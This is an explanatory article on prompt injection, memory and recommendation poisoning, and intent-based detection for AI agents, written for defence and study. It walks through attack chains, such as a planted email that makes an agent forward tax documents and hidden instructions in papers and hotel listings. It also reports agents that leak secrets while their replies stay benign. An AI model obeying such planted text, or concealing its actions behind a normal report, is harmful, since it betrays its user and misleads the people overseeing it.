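# Intent-Based Detection of Threats to AI Agents and the Decisions They Influence

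## How content that an AI agent reads can become an action

Intent-based detection is a group of methods for protecting AI agents from hostile text. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools such as email, search, files or payments. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant text that makes the agent act against its user or distorts what the agent tells the user. An intent-based detector judges the aim of a piece of content, the model or an action, whereas a conventional filter looks for known signs of attack, such as a suspicious phrase. Where an intent-based detector can intervene depends on the steps by which text becomes an action.

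### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), an agent also takes in information from its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes things outside itself through tools or messages to other agents. Chu argues that filters on the input and output are enough for a model that does none of this, but an agent also acts between the two.

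The model acts by writing a tool call, which is a request for outside software to carry out an operation such as sending an email. The software performs the operation with the permissions that the user or operator has granted and returns the result to the model as more text. The model reads the result and either writes another tool call or gives its final reply. For example, to move a dentist appointment to Thursday, the model might search the calendar, check that Thursday is free, change the entry and briefly confirm the change.

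At each turn, the model works from its context, which is all the text it can take into account. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent's context as containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, the earlier tool calls and their results. Some models then write out reasoning before producing the next tool call or reply.

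### One sequence, no enforced boundary

These parts of the context deserve very different degrees of trust. The operator wrote the system prompt and the user wrote the request, but a tool result may contain text from anyone who can publish a web page or send the user an email. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that neither its operator nor its user wrote or vouched for.

The software around the model usually knows where each part came from. But before the model can process the parts, the software joins them into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Developers can put markers between the parts and train the model to respect them, but the markers are also tokens and may not affect how it treats the text. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context flattening" for the result, in which a stranger's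 sentence and the user's request end up side by side with little left to show that they differ in authority.

Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could give commands to the switch. A new signalling system in the 1980s fixed this by sending the commands over a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. In an SQL injection attack, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately.

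Language models have no equivalent, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts a likely continuation of the whole text so far, and at that level there is "only ever 'next token'", with no separate category for instructions. Training and markers make a model less likely to obey a stranger's sentence, but they do not make it impossible. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security group OWASP, also described the problem as unsolved at the architectural level, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports.

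### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Researchers first pictured a user typing hostile instructions into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker could be someone other than the user. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that places instructions in content the agent will read while doing someone else's task. The attacker can prepare a web page and wait for a search to bring it up, or email someone whose assistant reads their mail. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running a program of unknown origin, since the text could change what the application did next.

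David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job description, where one candidate has added hidden text instructing the model to approve the application. The recruiter supplied the CV as material to assess, but the model treats part of it as an instruction. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

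An agent can also read such an instruction in a CV or an email and carry on with its task unaffected. It is therefore necessary to distinguish injection presence, where the content contains an injected instruction, from injection success, where the agent follows it. A detector built to find one can score poorly when tested on the other.

### From an email to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case like this, in which the attacker wants the user's tax documents. The attack works as follows.

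1. The user makes the request. The agent already has permission to read, search and send mail, because the user granted it when setting up the agent.
2. The model writes a tool call for the unread messages, and the mail software returns twelve of them as text.
3. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward tax documents to an outside address.
4. The model processes the twelve messages together with the user's request, and treats the stranger's instruction as part of the job.
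5. The model writes a tool call to find the documents and another to send them. The mail software confirms that this user may send mail, and sends it.
6. The model writes a summary of the inbox. The summary can be accurate and complete, and need not mention the message that went out.

The mail software works correctly in the fifth step. It receives a well-formed request from an agent with the right permissions, and the request does not show whether it originated with the user or the stranger.

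The attack depends on the fourth step, and Jia and colleagues investigated when the model makes its choice. They replayed recorded episodes up to the point at which the agent had the injected instruction in its context, then let the agent continue several times from there. If an agent always obeys from one starting point and never obeys from another, what it had already read determined the outcome. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variation in outcomes when the model acted without writing out any reasoning. When it reasoned first, the figure fell to 62%, which means the model made part of the decision while reasoning, after it had read the content. Reasoning made successful attacks less frequent for Qwen3 but more frequent for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it did not reliably protect the agent.

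The inbox attack has worked on a real product. In 2025 the security company Radware found that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a connected Gmail account. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, an ordinary request to summarise the day's emails could trigger the leak. The data left from OpenAI's servers without passing through any device the user's employer managed, so the employer had almost no chance of noticing. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that OpenAI patched the flaw after Radware disclosed it. The entry classes the case as potential harm and reports no actual theft.

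Some of these attacks are easier to notice. In a demonstration that OpenAI published in December 2025, a user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. It never wrote the out-of-office reply, an omission the user would have noticed. OpenAI had found this attack with its own automated attacker and trained a new version of the agent to resist it, but the company still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

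### Silent Egress: when the answer looks normal

Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, measured how often an agent's reply reveals such an action. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model they ran locally, and always asked it to summarise a web page. Software automatically fetched the page and placed its title, description and text in the agent's context, which also held a made-up secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. That server belonged to the researchers and recorded every request, so they could count leaks from network traffic rather than rely on the agent's reply.

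The researchers put the instruction in four different parts of the page, led the agent to the page directly or through a redirect, and asked for the secret either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times, and the agent leaked data in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It leaked in 238 of the 240 runs that asked for the whole secret and in 185 of the 240 that asked for pieces, which was a longer and more error-prone task. In 95% of the successful attacks the final answer stayed benign, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed them. In 120 control runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the server.

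Lan and colleagues also tested several defences on one configuration, with 30 runs for each. Telling the agent in the system prompt never to follow instructions from web content reduced the number of runs with a leak from 30 to 20. Tags that marked the page as untrusted made no difference. A network rule that allowed requests only to approved addresses stopped every leak, although the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. An injection can therefore succeed even when the attack fails, which is one reason to distinguish the two when reading results.

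The 88% leak rate comes from a test with a small model, a minimal system prompt and a secret in plain view, so it is not an estimate for agents in use today. Lan and colleagues suspect that more capable models could do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully, but later evidence is mixed. The security company Zscaler found a live website with hidden instructions for agents to make a small cryptocurrency payment, and tested it on 26 models in a sandbox. Two Llama models and two Gemini models paid, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The finding about benign answers probably carries over to current agents better than the leak rate does, because any agent that makes tool calls before it replies can do one thing and report another, whatever the size of its model.

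### From one agent to the next

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One might read incoming mail, another draft replies and a third update customer records. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and the receiving agent often cannot tell which sentences originally came from a stranger. A single message can therefore affect decisions several steps away from the agent that read it. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an assistant able to read and send email could pass an injected instruction on to other people's assistants.

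Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested whether a planted instruction could spread through a relay of three email agents. The first agent had to acknowledge a meeting. Its background emails included a planted one with a harmless extra request to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. The second agent received the first agent's reply instead of the planted email, and the third received the second agent's reply. Every agent got a new ticket number, so none could succeed by copying an earlier result. Xiao counted an instruction as having spread only if both later agents did the new sum correctly. This happened in 19 of 72 chains with GPT-6 Luna and in none of 72 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The two models ran with different reasoning settings, so the gap may not be due to the models alone. The experiment also put each reply directly into the next agent's context,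 whereas a real agent might never have opened it. In addition, a model that follows a request to add seven might refuse a harmful one.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to give beliefs to one agent in a team of six coding agents, then checked whether the others wrote those beliefs into their own memory files. Harmful beliefs spread less readily than harmless ones. A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Because the first agent got its beliefs from its system prompt, the experiment tests how beliefs spread between agents, not how untrusted content compromises the first one.

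Agents can pass judgments to one another, as well as instructions. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) asked chains of three agents whether voters should recall particular Taiwanese officials, and showed ten one-sided social media comments to the first agent only. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's verdict by 0.171. The second and third agents saw only the official evidence and the previous agent's verdict and reasons, but their verdicts still shifted by 0.105 and 0.078, respectively.

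In that experiment the chain weakened the influence, but other chains have preserved or amplified it. *ValueFlow* (2026) found that value-laden content injected into a three-stage writing pipeline passed through the later agents almost undiminished. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports contamination in 40% of runs at the first of four agents and in 75% at the last. The later agents' access to evidence may explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues gave every agent the full evidence, and the agents moved part of the way back towards their own reading of it, whereas the later writers in *ValueFlow* depended on the outline or draft from the previous stage. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, checks at the boundaries between agents cut contamination of the final output from 75% to zero. Many chains end with a person, whose decision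 the output can sway even if no agent has taken a harmful action.

### How experiments measure attacks and detectors

Some of the usual measures describe the agent, and others describe the detector. Suppose 10 of 100 emails contain an injected instruction. Without a detector, the agent carries out the attacker's goal in 4 of those 10 cases. The same agent completes 45 of 50 tasks that its user sets. A detector then screens the 100 emails and flags 8 of the 10 attacks and 9 of the 90 harmless emails, for a total of 17.

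| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Utility | Share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes | 45 of 50, or 90% |
| Recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the detector flags | 9 of 90, or 10% |
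| Precision | Share of flags that are attacks | 8 of 17, or 47% |

The last two are easy to confuse. In the example, the false positive rate is only 10%, but more than half of the alerts are false because harmless emails outnumber attacks nine to one. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the material.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alert. AUROC does not depend on that threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, with a tie counting as half. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless messages score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but the detector may not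 be using it.

Xiao used the relay to test DonkeyRail, a public tool that flags a reply when its wording closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved. At the default threshold, it flagged 11 of the 19 GPT-6 Luna replies that spread the instruction, a recall of 58%. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, a false positive rate of 36%. These false alarms included every reply that had correctly quoted a message or reused a template at the user's request. Blocking or ignoring legitimate content or actions because they resemble an attack is called over-defence. Xiao then raised the threshold until the tool flagged none of a separate set of harmless replies. Recall fell to 1 in 19, and the tool still flagged 15 of the 192 legitimate test replies, which followed templates that Xiao had not used to set the threshold. DonkeyRail compares wording, and a permitted quotation can match the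 source more closely than a working attack does. This result is a reason to look for a better signal than resemblance, but it does not establish that intent is that signal.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many experiments with agents and detectors use the same public set of test cases. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments in which an agent can use 74 tools: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each environment also has its own list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives the attack cases:

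40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (banking) = 629.

The benchmark places each injected instruction in text that the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as the body of an email. The agent's tools actually change the simulated inbox or bank account. Ordinary code then compares the environment before and after to check whether the agent paid the bill and whether it sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

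The benchmark measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. An agent that refuses to do anything gets the best possible score on this last measure, zero, so the measure is only useful alongside the other two. One defence in the 2024 tests, a detector that checked every tool result and stopped the agent at any alert, raised so many false alarms that utility dropped sharply. The 2024 scores of individual models are now mainly of historical interest.

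Results from different papers are not always comparable, even when they all use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. Results also depend on how success is defined. Jia and colleagues scored the same banking runs twice. The attack success rate was 34% with the official check, which requires the attacker's goal to be met in full, and 48% with a rule that also counted partial compliance, such as a transfer to the attacker with the wrong subject line. Most benchmarks run each case only once, but Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same case could disagree up to 35% of the time for agents that reason before acting.

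Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to be extended, because a defence can easily stop a fixed list of attacks and still fail against an adaptive attack, one adjusted to that particular defence. In their own tests, for example, the most effective defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted content, so that an agent asked to summarise emails could not send one. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the cases the tools that the user's task required were also sufficient for the attack. Limits on tools also would not help against a hotel listing that contains an instruction to recommend that hotel, because the agent makes only the searches that the user wanted and the attack takes effect in its recommendation.

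## How manipulated content reaches a human decision through an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a quiet hotel near a conference centre. The agent reads thirty listings, one of which contains an instruction for AI assistants to rank that hotel first. The agent then recommends three hotels with that one at the top, and the user books it. The attacker succeeds without the agent making any forbidden tool call.

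In these attacks, a person takes the harmful step, relying on the agent's summary, ranking, recommendation or risk rating, whereas in the inbox attack the agent itself sent the tax documents. The person may be a traveller, a recruiter with a ranked list of candidates, or an analyst whose AI security tool has rated a malicious file as safe. Someone who has to approve an agent's actions is in the same position if they rely on the agent's own description of those actions.

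### How the warning signs disappear

First, selective or false content enters the agent's context. It may be an instruction, like the sentence in the listing, or an ordinary claim, such as an invented award. The agent then restates it in its own words. A person who opened the listing might have noticed the boastful tone, or at least that the hotel wrote it. In the agent's answer, the claim becomes "the quietest of the three", in the same even tone as everything else. To find the source, the user would have to open the listing and compare it with the answer. Few users will do this, because they asked the agent so that they wouldn't have to read thirty listings.

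A false claim can mislead people through an AI system even when the content contains no instructions to that system. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Germain published a made-up article and waited for AI systems to find it. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI then told people that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. Gemini gave no source for the claim, and Claude was not misled. According to an interview with Germain in Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the article was a post on a personal website with little traffic and cited a supposed contest in South Dakota.

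### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in their own papers. The text was white or microscopically small, so a language model would read text that a human would miss. Journals ask other researchers to review papers before publication, and some reviewers now use chatbots to help. A hidden instruction could therefore influence the review and, through it, the editor's decision.

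*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports a search of a public preprint server that found 18 papers containing hidden instructions for AI models. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined the review, with four strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a minimum because authors could insert the text for peer review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

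It is unclear how well these instructions worked. Lin cites an earlier study in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden prompt from a real preprint and found no clear benefit. The model still included negatives despite being told to leave them out, and it rated the paper very highly even without the prompt. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

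One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. The hidden sentence is the same whether the author meant to catch reviewers using AI or to get a better review, so Lin judges its purpose by who stood to gain.

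The case also drew attention to inconsistent rules. At the time, Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Lin recommends that journals screen submissions for hidden text and set penalties for authors and reviewers, but considers a complete ban on AI impractical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence openly used AI for its large 2026 research conference, where every paper received an unscored AI-written review in addition to the human reviews.

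### Recommendation poisoning

Companies have aimed similar instructions at consumer AI assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft described a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own AI assistant with text already filled in. The text contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant does so, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

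Because the request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, even an assistant that perfectly separates its user's instructions from web page text could obey it.

Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts that Microsoft published ask the assistant to treat a site as an authority, but the most aggressive ones add passages of advertising to its memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools for adding such buttons, which their makers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

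These figures count attempts. Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. It does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction, and it did not measure whether anyone's decision changed. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking a button is hypothetical.

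### How one exposure affects later advice

Memory makes this delay possible. Many assistants save notes about the user, such as preferences and current projects, and the software adds relevant notes to the context of later conversations. A planted note can affect advice only if the assistant saves it, the software retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model uses it.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these three steps separately on six models. They paired ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. Of the 700 pairs, 500 concerned what the assistant would say and 200 concerned what it would do with tools. Each document contained text meant to make the assistant save the false memory. For the later steps, the researchers placed false memories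 among harmless ones and started a new conversation without the document.

The researchers tested saving on all 500 pairs about what the assistant would say, and retrieval and use on 200 false memories sampled from those pairs:

- **Saving.** When the model managed its own memory, it saved the false note in 64% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% with GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. When a separate program decided what to keep, the range was 14% to 86%.
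- **Retrieval.** A separate model, which chose the memories for each new conversation, picked the false note 90% to 95% of the time if the conversation was on a related subject, and 3% to 8% of the time if it was not.
- **Use.** With the note in context, the assistant's answers reflected it in 42% to 85% of related conversations and in at most 6% of unrelated ones.

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates for each step gives a rough estimate of 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%, for a related conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues put the combined rate at 41% to 74% across the six models for related conversations and at 1% or less for unrelated ones. A few random questions would therefore probably not reveal that an assistant had been poisoned.

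Attacks that succeeded in the experiment also worked on real products, planting the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT's web interface and 24 of 25 on Claude's. An optimised warning in the system prompt reduced the saving rate to about 6% or less on every model, but an adaptive attack raised it back to 65% on Kimi K2.6.

A long history with the user offers some protection. *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled several memory systems with harmless conversations before the attack. Poisoning still worked but had less effect, because the planted notes had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval. The assistants performed their tasks about as well as before, but those using three of the memory systems became worse at recalling the genuine conversations.

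*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an attack looks like from outside. In one example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine expense summary and gets a complete one that names Harbor Clearing instead.

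The benchmark has 288 cases of this kind, which the researchers ran on four combinations of agent software and model. In 56% of the later sessions where the agent had already saved the rule, it adopted the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as looping or contradicting itself. The initial task had explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made saving more likely. The 56% therefore measures how well a saved rule stays hidden, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would save one.

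### Content from a provider with its own interests

An agent with information about a hotel and access to a guest's notes, preferences and past trips can make a more personal case for the hotel than the hotel could, because the hotel doesn't know the guest. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider (a business that supplies information about its own product) could exploit this advantage.

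In the experiments, the provider could write only the text attached to its own product. It could not see the user's information, change the facts about any product, or give the agent new permissions. Its text gave the agent general directions to keep the focus on the product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with next steps. The agent filled in the personal details itself.

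GPT-5 acted as the assistant and chose among three products, in 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty. Six language models took turns playing the user. The researchers counted how often the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product, first with neutral text and then with the provider's directions. They did this in three existing test environments for agents that offer help unprompted:

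| Environment | Neutral text | Provider's directions | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE, where the agent can read the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL, where software first decides whether the agent should speak up | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim, where the agent retrieves memories about the user | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The personal connection mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, directions to focus on the product led to a choice rate of 44%. Adding the connection to the user raised this to 80%, but adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34%. In a separate test, roughly doubling the length of the impersonal proposals raised acceptance only from 56% to 61%, while proposals that correctly matched the product to the user reached 91%.

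Wang and colleagues also tested 25 requests, such as taking on unpaid work or a recurring commitment, in conversations of up to five exchanges where the user could object. Full agreement rose from 2 cases to 6. The agent supported the provider's goal at some point in 23 of the 25 conversations, compared with 8 under neutral conditions, so it often argued for the provider without persuading the user.

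The provider's product always met the user's core requirements, and the attack was less effective when the product was clearly worse than its rivals. All the users were simulated, so these percentages are not estimates for real customers. The researchers used known injection patterns and did not test whether defences would stop them.

### Experiments with people

Most experiments with human participants have started with an assistant that was already biased. In the five described here, the researchers wrote the hidden aim into the assistant's instructions, as a dishonest operator might, instead of planting it in content. The results show how far people follow a biased assistant, but not how often planted text can bias one.

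In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine a decision, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4o. In the financial cases, they switched to a harmful option 28% of the time with a neutral assistant and 61% of the time with one that secretly promoted a harmful option. (The paper's abstract gives 36% and 62%.) In the emotional cases, the figures were 13% and 42%. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase switching. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87% of those who discussed a financial decision with the version without the list.

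The choices in that study were hypothetical, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book that they could keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. The last column of the table shows how accurate those answers were, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

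| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

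Showing sponsored books first made no significant difference compared with the search page, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but it was still more persuasive than either kind of placement. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still kept the book.

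The largest experiment suggests that manipulative language does not reliably predict influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read one-sided information cards. The model generally changed opinions more than the cards did on policy and finance, but the health results were mixed.

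In the policy conversations, a model told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, did so in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for a model given only the hidden goal. The two did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people, but a detector that counted such tactics would have rated the first model over three times as manipulative as the second.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch with 1,035 people who sought everyday advice from GPT-4o. Four existing methods for detecting manipulation or measuring persuasion gave the conversations scores that did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the change in belief directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

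Warnings can help if they are specific. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that marks manipulative passages as they appear, names the tactic and explains the hidden incentive behind it. Among 488 people who took advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, those who saw these explanations shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78% less. The labels in the book experiment only marked products as sponsored, which may be why they had so little effect, although the two experiments also measured different things. Such explanations also depend on identifying the tactic and the incentive correctly.

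### Why this route is harder to detect

In the inbox attack, a detector can look for the instruction in the email or the tool call that sends documents to a stranger. A false article like Germain's contains no instruction, and an agent that uses it to answer a question may make no tool call beyond an ordinary search. The detector can then examine only the recommendation, which is what the user asked for.

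Researchers can recognise a distorted recommendation by running the same task with and without the manipulated content, but a detector in daily use normally has only one run to examine. If manipulated content changes which hotel the agent recommends, the detector has no second answer to compare with the first. With poisoned memory, the content that introduced a saved rule may no longer exist, and the rule can look just like a real user preference.

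Persuasion also overlaps with ordinary marketing. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that a person can weigh, and manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning. The provider experiment fits neither category neatly. The agent's proposal could be accurate and suit the user, but the user did not know that a seller had directed the agent to make it, and checking each sentence for truth would not reveal this.

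Google treats attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search engine as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the company made this explicit in May 2026 without adding new rules.

An instruction for AI assistants to rank a hotel first is relatively easy to classify, because it addresses the agent and gives a guest no information. A claim that the rooms are quiet is much harder to classify, because the same wording can be honest on one hotel's page and a lie on another's. A detector would need evidence about the rooms to tell the two apart.

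## Choosing whose intent the detector should judge

Before anyone can detect hostile intent, they have to decide whose intent to examine. In work on AI agents, the word can refer to any of these:

- the sender's aim, which is what the person who sent the content hopes to achieve
- what the text asks for, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason
- what the model is disposed to follow, which means the instructions that will steer its next step
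- what the user asked for
- what the operator deployed the agent to do

These intents usually agree. When they don't, a detector can judge one correctly and still let an attack through or block honest work.

### One invoice, five answers

Suppose Priya manages projects at a building firm, and an agent handles her email. She tells it to deal with the invoices in her inbox. In one message, her colleague Tom writes, "Forward the attached invoice to the new accounts address," and gives the address.

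Tom means well, but that morning he believed a forged notice that the accounts department had a new mailbox. The mailbox belongs to a fraudster, who can use a genuine invoice to make a convincing copy with different bank details. The firm deployed the agent to sort email and to send invoices only to addresses on the accounts department's list, which does not include the new address.

| Whose intent | Answer in this case | Does it reveal a problem? |
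|---|---|---|
| The sender's aim | Tom wants the invoice to reach the right people | No |
| What the text asks for | Send a document to a stated address | Only to a detector that flags every such request |
| What the model is disposed to follow | It is about to use the address in Tom's email | Only to a detector that objects to any instruction from an email |
| What the user asked for | Deal with the invoices | No, because forwarding one fits the request |
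| What the operator deployed the agent to do | Send invoices to listed addresses | Yes |

Small changes to the story would change some of these answers but not others. If a fraudster had sent the same sentence from Tom's account, only the sender's aim would be different. If Priya had asked for a summary of her inbox, forwarding anything would go beyond her request, and comparing the action with the request would reveal that. If the accounts department really had moved but nobody had updated the list, the operator's rule would block a legitimate email.

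### What a detector can observe and what it has to infer

A detector has to infer the sender's aim from the sender's address, any earlier correspondence and the wording. In Tom's case even a correct inference leads to the wrong decision, because his purpose is honest and a detector that confuses it with the effect of his request will let the invoice go. The sender's aim matters more when content contains no instruction, as with a hotel's false claim to have quiet rooms. There, the hotel's dishonest purpose is the only one of the five that is improper.

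The detector can more easily establish what the text asks for, because it can read the words directly. It still has to infer whether a sentence is an instruction to the agent or to a person, or a quotation. Tom, for instance, was writing to Priya. The usual error is to treat a risky request as proof of a hostile sender, which leads to over-defence.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, show that a request alone cannot establish malicious intent. One of them reviewed all 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, and found for each an ordinary situation in which a real user would want the same thing. A user might change the recipient of a recurring payment because a landlord's billing details had changed, or email their passport and bank details to an agency they had hired to handle a visa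 application. The exercise shows that an innocent explanation is always possible, though not that it is always likely. Few people ask an agent to send their passport number to a stranger, so the request is still evidence of intent.

Saying that a model is disposed to follow an instruction predicts its behaviour and does not imply that the model wants anything. A detector can observe the tool call once the model has written it, and sometimes the reasoning before it. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also examine its internal calculations. The detector has to infer what caused the call. Priya told the agent to deal with invoices and Tom told it where to send one, and both instructions may have contributed to the same call. IntentGuard is one defence that tries to identify which instructions the model is about to follow. Someone who confuses these with the instructions in the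 text will conclude that an injection succeeded just because it was present.

The user's request is on record, but it is often a single short sentence, so the detector has to infer its limits. "Deal with the invoices" probably covers forwarding them, but Priya did not say whether that includes forwarding them to a new address. The record can also be misleading, because it includes any instructions that a company has put behind a "Summarize with AI" button.

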